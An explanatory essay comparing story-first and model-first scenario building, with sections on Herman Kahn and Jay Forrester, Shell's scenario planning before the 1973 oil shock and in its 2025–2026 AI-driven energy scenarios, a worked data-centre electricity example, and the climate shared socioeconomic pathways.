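# Narrative-first and model-first scenarios of technological futures

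## What is the difference between starting from a story and starting from a model?

Governments, companies and researchers describe the long-range future in two main ways. Some first write a story, a chain of causes and effects leading from the present to a later state of the world, and then attach numbers to it. Others first build a model, a set of equations or rules that turns input numbers into output numbers, and take dates and quantities from its results. The oil company Shell is the best-known user of stories. Climate researchers match five storylines with computed figures in their shared socioeconomic pathways. *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of how AI might develop, joins a dated story to forecasting models. Finished work of either kind usually contains both prose and charts, so it is hard to tell from the result which method produced it.

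### The terms

A scenario describes a course of events leading from the present to a possible future. Its storyline, or narrative, is the part written in words.

Practitioners disagree about what counts as a scenario. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) gathered more than 400 passages from the planning literature that describe scenarios, kept the 77 that define the term, and counted the words in them. From the counts they assembled a composite definition: scenarios concern the future and forces outside the planner's control, they are plausible and take the form of a story, and they come in sets whose members differ from one another. This definition partly reflects their sources, most of which belong to one school, intuitive logics, whose members build scenarios through group discussion. *What use are scenarios?*, by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, takes an equally strict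 view and holds that computer models produce projections, not scenarios. Energy modellers, by contrast, tend to apply the word to numbers. One definition in the Openmod Initiative's glossary treats a scenario as a dataset, so changing any single input creates a new one. A broad definition, which allows either words or numbers to describe the course of events, suits a comparison of the two methods because it excludes neither in advance.

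A forecast is a statement of what its maker expects to happen, ideally with a probability. A projection is what a model yields under certain assumptions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change distinguishes the two in wording that California's utility regulator, the CPUC, reproduces in its *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*. A climate forecast estimates how the climate will evolve from its actual state, while a climate projection simulates the response to an assumed path of emissions that may or may not occur. A conditional forecast is a claim that something will happen in the world if a condition is met. A projection becomes a conditional forecast only when somebody trusts the model enough to make that claim.

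The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes several scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history'*, explains that the Current Policies scenario counts only policies already in law or in force, while the Stated Policies scenario adds firmly developed plans. Both are projections that follow assumptions forward. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario starts with a limit of 1.5C on warming in 2100 and works back to the steps that would achieve it. That makes it a normative scenario, one that describes a recommended future rather than an expected one.

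### Two origins

Story-first work began at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, where Herman Kahn studied nuclear war in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war with each other, so Kahn had no record to extrapolate from and wrote hypothetical wars instead. Those in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) combined casualty estimates with accounts of how survivors would live and rebuild, according to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*. The word "scenario" came from theatre and film. Spaniol and Rowland repeat a story that the humorist Leo Rosten proposed it because "screenplay" sounded undignified, and that Kahn liked its emphasis on making a story rather than a forecast. With Anthony Wiener, Kahn later defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events". Goeminne and Mutombo point out in *The Field of Scenarios* that the two would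 not have used the word for a prediction. Kahn's work always involved some formal reasoning, though. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* describes the 1960 book as an application of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice.

Model-first work began later, with a problem in appliance factories. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had built radar control systems and an early digital computer, moved to its management school in 1956. Forrester's *The beginning of system dynamics* traces the method to a puzzle at General Electric, whose appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half their workers. Managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester asked how the company made decisions about hiring and stock, ruled columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders, and worked out week by week what those decisions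 would produce. Employment could rise and fall even when orders held constant, so the company's own rules were enough to cause the swings. The method became system dynamics, the simulation of systems whose parts feed back on one another. Lane's *Fons et origo* (2022) treats Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as its founding work. Forrester later modeled cities and then the world economy, and the world model led to *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

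### Three tests

Three questions place any piece of work on the line between these two traditions.

A scenario leans towards the story if its makers settled on a chain of events before calculating anything, and towards the model if they started with the equations. Which came first can be hard to tell from outside. For example, a modeller who decides in advance to run a "boom" case and a "bust" case already has two stories in mind.

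The difference is whether the story or the model can overturn the other, which does not always depend on which came first. Forrester's study of cities began with conversations, when a former mayor of Boston brought in people with long experience of running cities to explain how cities work. The resulting model implied that low-cost housing, then a favoured remedy for poor districts, made poverty worse, because it occupied land that employers could have used and drew in people who needed jobs. Officials objected strongly, but Forrester stood by the model's result. Kunc, in *Integrating system dynamics and scenarios*, calls whichever part can overturn the other the dominant method, and separates models that develop scenarios from models that support scenarios people have already written.

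Scenario makers may report one path, a set of paths, or a distribution, meaning a range of outcomes with a probability for each part of it. Those who start from a story typically report a set of paths without probabilities, while those who start from a model typically report a distribution, since a computer can run an equation thousands of times and nobody can write thousands of storylines.

When the answers conflict, the most important one is whether the story or the model can overturn the other, because that determines which one's mistakes remain in the final draft.

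### One question, worked both ways

How much electricity will the world's data centres use in 2035? The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their 2025 use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), a small part of the world consumption of 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

Suppose an author writes two storylines before choosing any figures. In "Build-out", AI agents take over much routine office work, investors keep paying, and governments clear the way for new power lines. In "Queue", revenue falls short of expectations, towns block construction, and projects wait years for a grid connection. The author then picks figures that feel right: 2,400 TWh in 2035 for Build-out and 800 TWh for Queue.

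The author then checks both scenarios against the grid. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, Build-out's 2,400 TWh is a constant draw of 274 gigawatts (GW), up from 55 GW in 2025, so load would have to grow by about 22 GW every year for ten years. The IEA's central projection of 950 TWh in 2030 implies growth of about 11 GW a year, and according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the wait for a grid connection can reach five to ten years in many places. If grids can add 11 GW a year until 2030 and 15 GW a year after that, the ceiling in 2035 is 185 GW, or roughly 1,620 TWh a year, which is less than Build-out needs.

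The author can cut the figure or add an event that raises the ceiling, such as data centres burning gas to make their own power. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may serve data centres by 2030. Even 27 GW on top of the grid supply would raise the ceiling only to about 1,860 TWh, so the author adds the gas plants, lowers the figure to 1,800 TWh and keeps the plot. Queue passes easily, but its figure implies less than 4 GW of new load a year. Load grew by about 8 GW in 2025 alone, so the storyline has to explain what cuts the pace by more than half.

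Suppose another author begins with an equation:

E₂₀₃₅ = 485 × e^(5a + 5b)

Here E₂₀₃₅ is electricity use in 2035 in TWh, e is the constant 2.718, and a and b are yearly growth rates for 2025 to 2030 and for 2030 to 2035. These two rates are the model's parameters, the numbers it needs as input. Modellers measure parameters where they can and otherwise guess them. Kunc lists expert judgement and even users' guesses among the accepted sources. Past growth is a partial guide. Data-centre consumption grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and by 17% in 2025. For a, the author uses a bell curve centred on 0.13, or about 14% a year, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.03. For b, the centre is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.06, wider because the 2030s are harder to predict. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer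 then draws a pair of values at random from these curves, calculates E₂₀₃₅, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The median result is about 1,320 TWh, with half of the runs above it and half below. The mode, the single most likely value, is about 1,180 TWh. It is lower than the median because growth compounds, which stretches the high end of the distribution further than the low end. Two people could quote the median and the mode from the same simulation and seem to disagree. Eighty per cent of runs fall between about 860 and 2,030 TWh.

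To get a story, the author picks one run. Suppose the values drawn for a and b are 0.10 and 0.13, which gives 800 TWh in 2030 and about 1,530 TWh in 2035. The author can narrate this as years of waiting for connections, followed by a surge once new lines and chip factories open. The story is reasonable, but the equation contains no connections, lines or factories. A run with 0.17 and 0.06 also ends at about 1,530 TWh but reaches 1,135 TWh in 2030, which the author could describe as an early boom followed by saturation. Because the equation doesn't include the grid, about 27% of all runs also end above 1,620 TWh, the ceiling that forced a rewrite of Build-out.

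### What a number does beside a story

In the equation, the story follows from the numbers, so changing a growth rate changes the whole path and whatever the author wrote about it. The grid ceiling is a check on the storylines. Neither storyline came from it, but a figure above the ceiling could be ruled out, which would require a new event in the plot.

Other numbers only give the reader a sense of scale. The 800 TWh in Queue could have been 750 or 850 without changing any event.

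An author may also use a number only to lend a story authority. The IEA reports that large users in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked to connect about 63 GW by December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026, in a state whose record peak demand is 85 GW. Quoting the larger figure in Build-out would make the storyline seem based on measurement, but the figure would be neither an input nor a limit, and the IEA warns that it is uncertain what share of such projects will be built. An analyst can tell these roles apart by changing or deleting the number and seeing what else has to change. If only the reader's confidence changes, the number was there only for authority.

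### Why the order matters when most work is mixed

Few scenarios start purely from a story or purely from a model. Goeminne and Mutombo sort scenarios by whether they address what will happen, what can happen or how to reach a target, but they expect most real ones to be hybrids that also mix qualitative and quantitative methods. The IEA's data centre scenarios, for example, combine a numerical model with judgements about causes. The model starts from industry projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship. The IEA adds three cases to its central Base Case, each with a short verbal rationale. Consumption in 2035 passes 1,700 TWh in Lift-Off, where supply bottlenecks ease, reaches about 970 TWh in High Efficiency, and levels off near 700 TWh in Headwinds, where adoption is slow and local obstacles delay construction. The IEA assigns no probabilities to the cases. In 2026, booming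 investment and longer project lists seemed to call for a higher Base Case, but the IEA's analysts left it almost unchanged because they judged that financial and physical frictions would hold growth back.

When a story and a model are combined, whichever comes first shapes the other and makes some errors more likely. If the story comes first, the usual errors are wrong quantities and omissions. Build-out was coherent throughout but included an impossible figure, which the check caught only because the author thought of the grid. A future that nobody thought to write can't be checked at all. If the model comes first, the risk is that its structure is wrong. Kunc notes that a Monte Carlo exercise varies the parameters but not the structure. The range of 860 to 2,030 TWh therefore reflects uncertainty about growth rates but not about whether steady growth is the right equation, and more runs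 would not add a grid to the model.

A hybrid can catch both kinds of error if the story and the model can each lead to changes in the other, but it can also hide them. When a storyline supplies every assumption and value in a model, as Kunc describes for one type of integration, the model can expose a contradiction among those assumptions, but agreement between its output and the storyline is not independent evidence for either.

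## How does Shell build scenarios from stories?

Intuitive logics, the discussion-based school of scenario building, developed at Shell in the late 1960s. At the time, Shell used a system called Unified Planning Machinery to plan every stage from the oil well to the petrol station. It planned six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. That assumption could be badly wrong. In a 2017 booklet on its World Energy Model, Shell recalls a 1967 forecast that put energy demand outside the Communist countries at 485 exajoules in 2000. The actual figure was about 325.

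In 1967, Shell planners Jimmy Davidson and Ted Newland began studying alternative futures up to the year 2000 with the Hudson Institute, founded by Herman Kahn in 1961 (Polytechnique Insights, *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*). Davidson then brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who headed planning at Shell's French company, to get senior executives' attention (Harvard Business Review, 2013). Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) covers this history up to the 1973 oil shock, and a sequel published the same year covers short-term scenarios.

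### The steps of the method

Planners start from a decision someone has to make, because it determines how far ahead they must look. In the early 1970s a new oil facility typically took about 5 years to come into service and 15 years to pay for itself, so a company ordering refineries had to consider what conditions might be like in the late 1980s.

They then interview the managers who will make the decisions, to learn what worries them and what they take for granted. Some of the scenarios Wack's team built in later years went unused, and each time Wack said this was because they did not address the managers' deepest concerns.

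After the interviews, planners separate what is already determined from what is uncertain. A predetermined element is an event that has happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad a few days later and Benares two days after that. A critical uncertainty is an unknown that matters to the outcome.

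The critical uncertainties supply the scenario logics, the causal ideas that distinguish one storyline from another. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the usual workshop method, which is to choose the two most uncertain drivers and combine them into four themes. Wack tried much the same method in France in 1970. He built four scenarios from whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the French government would liberalise its oil market. They yielded only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions", and Wack came to regard such combinations as a preliminary exercise.

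Two drivers also leave out a lot. Six countries form 15 pairs, and if each pair may or may not go to war, there are 32,768 possible combinations. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that searches such combinations for every outcome reachable within a few events. Starting from the situation in January 2021, it produced eight storylines for six countries. Three wars broke out among those countries by January 2026, and each matched the ending of one of the storylines. The researchers wrote the program's rules after those wars had begun, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast made in 2021 would have been.

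Planners next write each logic out as a storyline. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual standards. A storyline must be possible but need not be likely, and it must be consistent, bear on the decision and challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure, rather than being three versions of one base case. Names help managers remember what drives each storyline. Wack later admitted that one 1972 set was clumsy because it had six scenarios and no proper names.

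Planners then put numbers on the storylines and revise any parts that prove inconsistent. Finally, they choose signposts, which are observable events that would show which storyline is unfolding. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, Shell compared events with two outlooks for the recession, Severe-yet-Sharp and Deeper-and-Longer. Shell's *Signals & Signposts* reports that the actual course had so far stayed between the two. Shell's current scenarios also contain possible signposts. In Surge, technology companies pay for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, while in Archipelagos that technology is dropped early, so a series of large orders from technology companies would be evidence for Surge.

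### Oil supply before the 1973 shock

Shell concluded from its planning studies that oil buyers would soon lose their advantage over sellers, that spare production capacity would almost vanish, and that the Gulf states would have to supply whatever the rest of the world could not. Those states would probably limit output to make their reserves last. These findings led Shell to try scenario planning in 1971.

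The 1971 set had four scenarios. One continued the existing plan. In another, oil companies' payments to producer governments tripled after 1975, when the Teheran Agreement that set those payments was due for renegotiation. In the third, the economy grew at half the planned rate, and in the last, coal and nuclear power replaced some oil. Although the scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, top managers could not use them.

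Wack did not blame the managers, who routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling. Geologists helped them judge those risks with theories and comparisons to similar rock formations, but the scenarios listed uncertainties without giving them a way to weigh one against another.

The planners therefore studied the main actors one at a time. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so its government had good reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. Oil companies wanted Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the Saudi government could not usefully spend the income. No exporter had both large reserves and a large need for money. Consuming countries' imports, which had long grown by one and then two million barrels a day each year, were about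 to grow faster. A price rise now looked predetermined, but its date and size were still uncertain.

In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. The A-family assumed a supply disruption in 1975 and varied the response between private enterprise, government intervention and no solution. The B-family assumed that enough oil would somehow appear, as most managers believed, and showed what would have to happen for them to be right. One B scenario required ten years of low growth, which voters and governments would not accept. Another, the "three-miracles" scenario, required exploration to succeed everywhere, producer governments to sell as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply.

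Numbers mattered most in that scenario. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed. If the provinces were independent, the chance of three given provinces all succeeding was less than 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). An estimate could rule out a storyline here, much as the grid ceiling ruled out the first version of Build-out.

### Why managers did not act, and what Wack changed

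Top management was impressed enough to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. The next tier of managers listened with interest, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard.

Wack explained that managers choose among the options visible in their own mental model of the world. For years, Shell's managers had worked from a model in which their job was to explore, build refineries, order tankers and expand markets. A report on a different world could interest them without changing that model, so Wack stopped treating a good document as the goal, and the planners set out to change how managers saw their business.

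In the 1973 scenarios, the planners dropped the B-family and made the disruption the baseline, which they called the rapids. To address managers' optimism in a booming economy, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. Managers could use these to measure what Shell would lose by preparing too early. The planners also told each part of the company what to expect. Exploration managers would lose most of their concessions, and refiners and marketers would be in a low-growth industry. Since nobody knew when the disruption would come, the planners simulated a shock before, during and after an economic downturn.

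In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East and Arab oil producers imposed an embargo. Wack wrote that these events soon convinced any managers who still had doubts, and that the planners appreciated the power of their scenarios only then.

### Where the numbers enter

Wack thought modelling was "the enemy of thought", according to Shell, while Newland wanted numbers as evidence of careful thinking. The rapids scenarios contained few numbers. In 1974 the team tried a global energy model of 3,000 equations, which took 20 hours to run on a mainframe and won little support because people could not see how its parts connected. Planners worked out oil demand on paper until 1992 and first used computers for the 1995 scenarios. The World Energy Model, begun in 2005, first supported a published set of scenarios in 2008.

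According to the 2017 booklet, the scenario team turns a storyline into figures by setting 75 model inputs, which cover population, economic growth, technology, resources, environmental pressures and people's choices. The model then calculates each country's demand for services such as travel and heating. Growth in demand typically speeds up when average income reaches about $4,000 a person and slows at around $15,000.

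Next the model divides this demand among electricity, gas and other forms of energy. It uses a multinomial logit, a formula that gives cheaper options a larger share without giving them the whole market. For two options the standard form is:

s₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c₂ − c₁)))

Here s₁ is the first option's market share, c₁ and c₂ are the two costs, and k measures how strongly buyers respond to a difference in cost. If k is 0.1 per dollar and gas heating costs $10 less than electric heating, gas gets about 73% of the market. Shell counts convenience as part of cost, and the storyline sets how much people value it. If people came to value the convenience of electric heating by an extra $10, the market would split 50:50.

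In the last step, the model compares demand with supply and adjusts prices. Very high or very low prices are a sign that the team's assumptions are inconsistent. Model results can also add to a story. While the team was building the Oceans scenario, the model showed strong and lasting growth in electricity use, so the team gave electricity a larger part in the storyline.

Shell says it once used numbers to reflect its stories and now uses them to test the stories, but the scenario team still makes the final decisions. Martin Haigh, who leads Shell's modelling, described the process for the 2023 scenarios in an interview with ORTEC, a software company that helped rebuild the model. After monthly workshops, the team revised the preliminary numbers to fit the narrative better or used them to fill in its details. Haigh called the process the most iterative so far, but by his account the team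 more often adjusted figures to suit a story than gave up a story because of its figures. Shell deliberately keeps many inputs outside the equations because a model's structure can otherwise determine the story and leave out political or social change.

### How the 2025 and 2026 scenarios treat AI

Shell made artificial intelligence a main driver in *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025). It revised two existing scenarios to account for AI. Archipelagos describes a world preoccupied with borders and trade security, and Horizon describes a path to net-zero emissions in 2050. Shell also added a scenario called Surge, in which governments largely accept AI and economic growth speeds up.

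In *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, a slide presentation for Shell, Wood (2025) uses a simple equation for Surge, in which gross domestic product (GDP) equals GDP per worker times the number of workers. AI raises output per worker and displaces some workers. If it raised output per worker by 10% and removed 3% of jobs, for example, GDP would rise by 6.7% (1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067). Wood's storyline also has quantum computing boost AI in the 2030s and bring on a "new technocratic era", neither of which comes from the equation.

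Shell (2026) announced its current scenarios on 15 January 2026 and describes Surge as the one with the highest growth assumptions. Growth is therefore an input to the energy model, which calculates the consequences. In Surge, China and the United States compete for dominance in AI, small nuclear reactors spread, and technology companies build factories for energy equipment.

| Scenario | Economic growth | Net-zero CO₂ emissions | Warming in 2100 |
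|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | Highest, driven by AI | 2080 | 2°C |
| Archipelagos | Low; economy 8% smaller than Horizon's in 2050 | First half of the 22nd century | About 2.5°C |
| Horizon | 2.5 to 3% a year in the late 2020s, then slower | 2050 | Well below 1.5°C |

In this set of scenarios, Shell treats AI mainly as a source of economic growth, a user of electricity, and a tool for running grids and cutting the cost of carbon removal. The scenarios explore how AI would change the energy system and do not forecast when AI will reach a given ability.

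### What Shell says a scenario is

Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) states in its cautionary note that the scenarios are meant to stretch managers "to consider even events that may only be remotely possible". They "are not intended to be projections or forecasts of the future", and they are not a strategy or business plan. The note warns investors not to rely on them when deciding whether to buy or sell Shell securities.

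The note describes Surge and Archipelagos as exploratory, meaning that Shell assumes no particular outcome and uses "plausible assumptions based on the data to determine what we believe could occur". Horizon is a normative scenario, in which Shell assumes that society pursues the 1.5°C limit and then sets out how this might happen. Shell says Horizon is based on what could be technically possible today, "but not necessarily plausible", depending on how widely and quickly people adopt the technology.

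Calling Horizon "normative" helps, because a reader could otherwise take it for a third guess about the future. Shell's claim that the scenarios are not projections is harder to accept, since Surge and Archipelagos both follow stated assumptions through a model. The 2026 page itself refers to "projected" warming in Archipelagos.

The same page also includes forecasts that net-zero emissions are "likely", though at an uncertain date, and that energy emissions will probably peak within a decade. All three scenarios eventually reach net zero, but Shell's team chose them and did not include a future in which the world never does. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how likely net zero is. Whether scenario makers should attach probabilities at all is a separate dispute.

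### Testing the success story

Shell's own account (2013) says that its decision makers in 1973 were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Later writers repeat the claim, and Abdelwahed and colleagues say that Shell's leaders had already worked through the disruption storyline when the embargo came.

The evidence comes mainly from people who worked on the scenarios or for the company. Wack directed the team, and Shell published the anniversary account. Wack's article is also more modest than the legend. The 1972 scenarios dated the disruption to 1975 and tied it to a negotiation over payments, though by 1973 the planners had stopped naming a date. As Abdelwahed and colleagues themselves note, Shell's scenarios dealt with producer revenues and oil supply rather than war. The planners were right about the pressure on supply, but much of that insight came from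 studies that preceded the scenarios. The scenarios added a way to persuade managers, and by Wack's count the 1972 version persuaded at most a third of the decision centres.

Shell's conduct is harder to compare with that of its rivals. Wack says that the company decentralised further and so adjusted faster to the turbulence, but it was already more decentralised than the other large oil companies. According to the introduction to Wack's article, other companies stockpiled oil after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, while Shell sold its surplus in 1981, before prices collapsed. Neither example shows what Shell would have done without scenarios, and Wack gives no figures for refinery or tanker orders at Shell and its competitors between September 1972 and October 1973. Those figures would be the best test of whether scenarios changed Shell's decisions, because after the embargo every oil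 company knew that the market had changed.

Scenarios could plausibly raise profits by helping managers notice real options, value them and decide when to use them, as Cornelius (2005) argues in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*. Real options are investments that give a company the right to expand or withdraw later without obliging it to do so. For example, a firm might buy land for a refinery and build only if demand grows. Cornelius was Shell's chief economist, and the argument that scenarios could help in this way still needs evidence from firms. But according to the magazine strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them.

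The study that advocates can most easily cite is Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), which reported that firms using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. The study's design cannot show whether planning made firms successful or successful firms were more likely to plan. Abdelwahed and colleagues lend some support to the second explanation, observing that structured scenario planning is largely confined to organisations that can afford a dedicated team.

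This can be misleading. Suppose that scenario planning has no effect, and that 40 of 100 strong firms and 10 of 100 weak firms use it. Then 80% of users are strong, against 40% of non-users, so users in a survey would appear twice as likely as non-users to be strong.

Studies that look inside organisations avoid part of this problem but measure less. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* reports a quasi-experiment, which tests an intervention without full random assignment. Scenario planning did not significantly change how agile participants thought their organisation was. That result counts against one of the benefits claimed for the method, although perceived agility is not a close measure of profit. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares one exercise that succeeded with one that failed.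 Two cases can suggest why an exercise fails, but they cannot show how often exercises fail or whether the successful organisation would have done as well without one.

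## How do climate researchers turn stories into numbers?

Shell's planners and modellers worked for one company, so they could resolve conflicts between story and figures in a workshop. Climate researchers work in many institutes around the world. One team's estimate of flood damage and another's estimate of the cost of cutting emissions are comparable only if both assume the same population, incomes and technology. Researchers therefore agree on a few storylines, and several modelling teams turn each one into numbers, usually following the story-and-simulation procedure. The best-known storylines are the five shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs).

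### The story-and-simulation cycle

In *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001), Alcamo divides the work among three groups. A scenario team runs the project, a larger panel writes the storylines, and modellers do the calculations. The panel for the World Water Vision, a study of the world's water in 2025, had 17 members. The equivalent group for the emission scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had 28, though not all were active.

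The team begins by proposing goals and an outline. The panel revises these and drafts the storylines. The team then puts numbers on the driving forces in each storyline, such as population and economic growth, and the modellers use them to calculate results such as emissions. At its next meeting the panel revises the storylines in light of the results. The team derives new inputs, the modellers rerun their models, and the cycle repeats until everyone accepts the draft. Outside reviewers comment, the team and panel make final changes, and the project publishes the scenarios. Alcamo's sample timetable allows three years for the whole process.

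The IPCC's A1 storyline, which Alcamo reprints, can illustrate the purpose of the second run. In A1 the economy grows by about 3% a year until 2100, while energy use per unit of output falls by 1.3% a year. Total energy use therefore grows by about 1.7% a year (1.03 × 0.987 = 1.017), or roughly fivefold in a century. If a panel had written this storyline and also wanted energy use to stay level, the first run would reveal the conflict. The panel would have to slow the economy or make efficiency improve by almost 3% a year, and then explain in words what caused the change.

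The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of ecosystems and human well-being, worked in this iterative way, using models to check its storylines as well as to supply figures. Many projects stop after one pass, so the model's results cannot change the story. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 energy studies that combined storylines with models, and concluded that researchers often recommend going back to the storylines after modelling but rarely do it. One team in the sample, which studied Britain's electricity networks, warned that modellers can also constrain a model so tightly that it reproduces the scenario exactly and only illustrates what the writers already thought.

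The cycle also assumes that a model already exists. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, this is normal in global studies, but in smaller-scale projects people usually write the story before they find or build a model.

### Two axes and five stories

One group of researchers set out several paths for greenhouse gas concentrations, including the much-disputed high-emissions path RCP8.5, and climate modellers simulated the resulting warming. Another group developed the SSPs, which describe the societies that might cause that warming or have to live with it.

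In *The roads ahead*, O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015) explain how they wrote these descriptions. They started from outcomes, whereas earlier scenario writers had usually sorted their futures by causes. The IPCC's scenarios of 2000, for instance, differed in how far the world favoured the economy over the environment and global over regional ties. O'Neill and colleagues instead used one axis for how hard a society would find mitigation (cutting emissions) and another for how hard it would find adaptation (coping with a changed climate). Both axes describe only the society, so the stories leave out climate change itself and any new climate policy. Other researchers can then add warming and policies to the same society and compare the results.

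| Pathway | Mitigation | Adaptation | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Easier | Easier | Governments invest in health and education, and consumers use fewer resources |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Moderate | Moderate | Trends stay close to historical patterns |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | Harder | Harder | Nationalism revives, trade barriers rise and education declines |
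| SSP4, Inequality | Easier | Harder | A well-educated, globally connected elite pulls away from everyone else |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | Harder | Easier | Open markets and abundant fossil fuels bring very fast growth |

Experts listed factors that might make mitigation or adaptation harder, in six groups: population, human development, economy and lifestyle, institutions, technology, and natural resources. The writers combined these into narratives, asked whether each would lead to its intended corner of the chart, and revised any that would not. They also posted drafts and received 38 pages of comments from 18 reviewers.

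Researchers chose some details to fit an intended outcome, and a reader could mistake these for predictions. Demographers have no agreed theory of how birth rates will change in countries where they are already low. For those countries, O'Neill and colleagues chose trends that would add to the difficulties each scenario was meant to have or widen the range across the scenarios. In SSP3, rich countries have few births and little immigration, which leaves them with a very old population that would struggle more with some effects of climate change.

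The middle pathway, SSP2, was also included for a practical reason. Scenario designers often choose an even number of scenarios so that nobody can treat the middle one as the forecast. Users of earlier sets had picked a favourite anyway, so the group included a central case and declared that it was no more likely than the rest. Demographers at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, worked on the SSPs, yet the institute's *Preparing population scenarios by age, sex, and level of education* calls SSP2 "most likely".

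### SSP3 from words to numbers

In SSP3, also called "A rocky road", countries turn inward because they worry about security and competitiveness. Governments put up barriers to trade in food and energy, several regions become more authoritarian, and international bodies weaken. O'Neill and colleagues condense this story into a table, where education is "low", income growth "slow", international trade "strongly constrained" and energy intensity (the energy used per unit of output) "high".

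*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes how groups of five to ten specialists then wrote input tables for modellers. These set out, still in words but in more detail than the stories, what to assume about matters such as fuel reserves, technology and lifestyles. Other teams projected population, urbanisation and GDP for each country.

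For population, *The human core of the shared socioeconomic pathways* (KC and Lutz, 2014) sorts countries into three groups: those where women had more than 2.9 children on average in 2005 to 2010, those where they had fewer, and rich OECD countries. For each group and pathway, it sets births, deaths and migration to low, medium or high. SSP3 has high death rates and low migration everywhere, and high birth rates everywhere except in the rich OECD countries. More than 550 population experts had contributed to the medium settings, which became SSP2. Modellers and demographers then agreed on settings for the other pathways in a series of meetings.

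Schooling has a large effect on these projections. In Ethiopia, women with no formal education have six children on average and women with secondary education have two. If 80% of women had no schooling and 20% had secondary education, the average would be 5.2 children. With half in each group it would be 4, even if fertility within each group stayed the same. SSP3 holds school enrolment rates constant, while SSP1 raises them quickly. The projected population in 2050 is 10.0 billion in SSP3 and 8.5 billion in SSP1, and by 2100 it is 12.6 billion and 6.9 billion.

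Three teams of economists turned the same stories into GDP projections, coordinating their assumptions on education and ageing with the demographers. Riahi and colleagues recommend the OECD team's figures for general use. In SSP3 the average world income in 2100 is only about $20,000 a year, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

Researchers then feed the population and GDP projections into integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and climate. The recommended run for SSP3 comes from AIM/CGE, a model at Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies. In that run, the world relies heavily on fossil fuels, with a rising contribution from coal, and farmers clear forest because the population is large and harvests per hectare improve slowly. A simple climate model, MAGICC, converts the run's emissions into atmospheric concentrations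 and warming.

SSP5 has the opposite story in most respects, and the numbers diverge accordingly:

| In 2100 | SSP3 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 12.6 billion | About 7 billion |
| Share living in cities | 60% | 92% |
| Average income | About $20,000 | Almost $140,000 |
| Size of the world economy (population × income) | About $250 trillion | Almost $1,000 trillion |
| Recommended energy and land model | AIM/CGE | REMIND-MAgPIE |

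Mitigation is hard in both SSP5 and SSP3, for different reasons. In SSP5 people can afford almost anything, but energy demand more than triples over the century and is met mostly with fossil fuels. In SSP3 the economy is a quarter the size of SSP5's, technical progress is slow, and governments will not cooperate. A policy that works in one may fail in the other, which a single high-emissions scenario would not show.

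Demographers have since revised the figures more often than the stories. IIASA's *Update of the human core of the SSPs* lists population projections from 2013, 2018 and 2023. The Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research centre in Vienna, says its latest version starts from 2020 and changes some assumptions for the years up to 2030 but keeps most of the long-term ones.

### One story, several models

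Six integrated assessment models produced 105 scenarios, including those with climate policies. For each pathway, Riahi and colleagues chose one run as the "marker", which later studies should use if they can use only one. They looked for a model that could represent the story's distinctive features and for five markers that were consistent with one another, so a marker is not a median or a best estimate.

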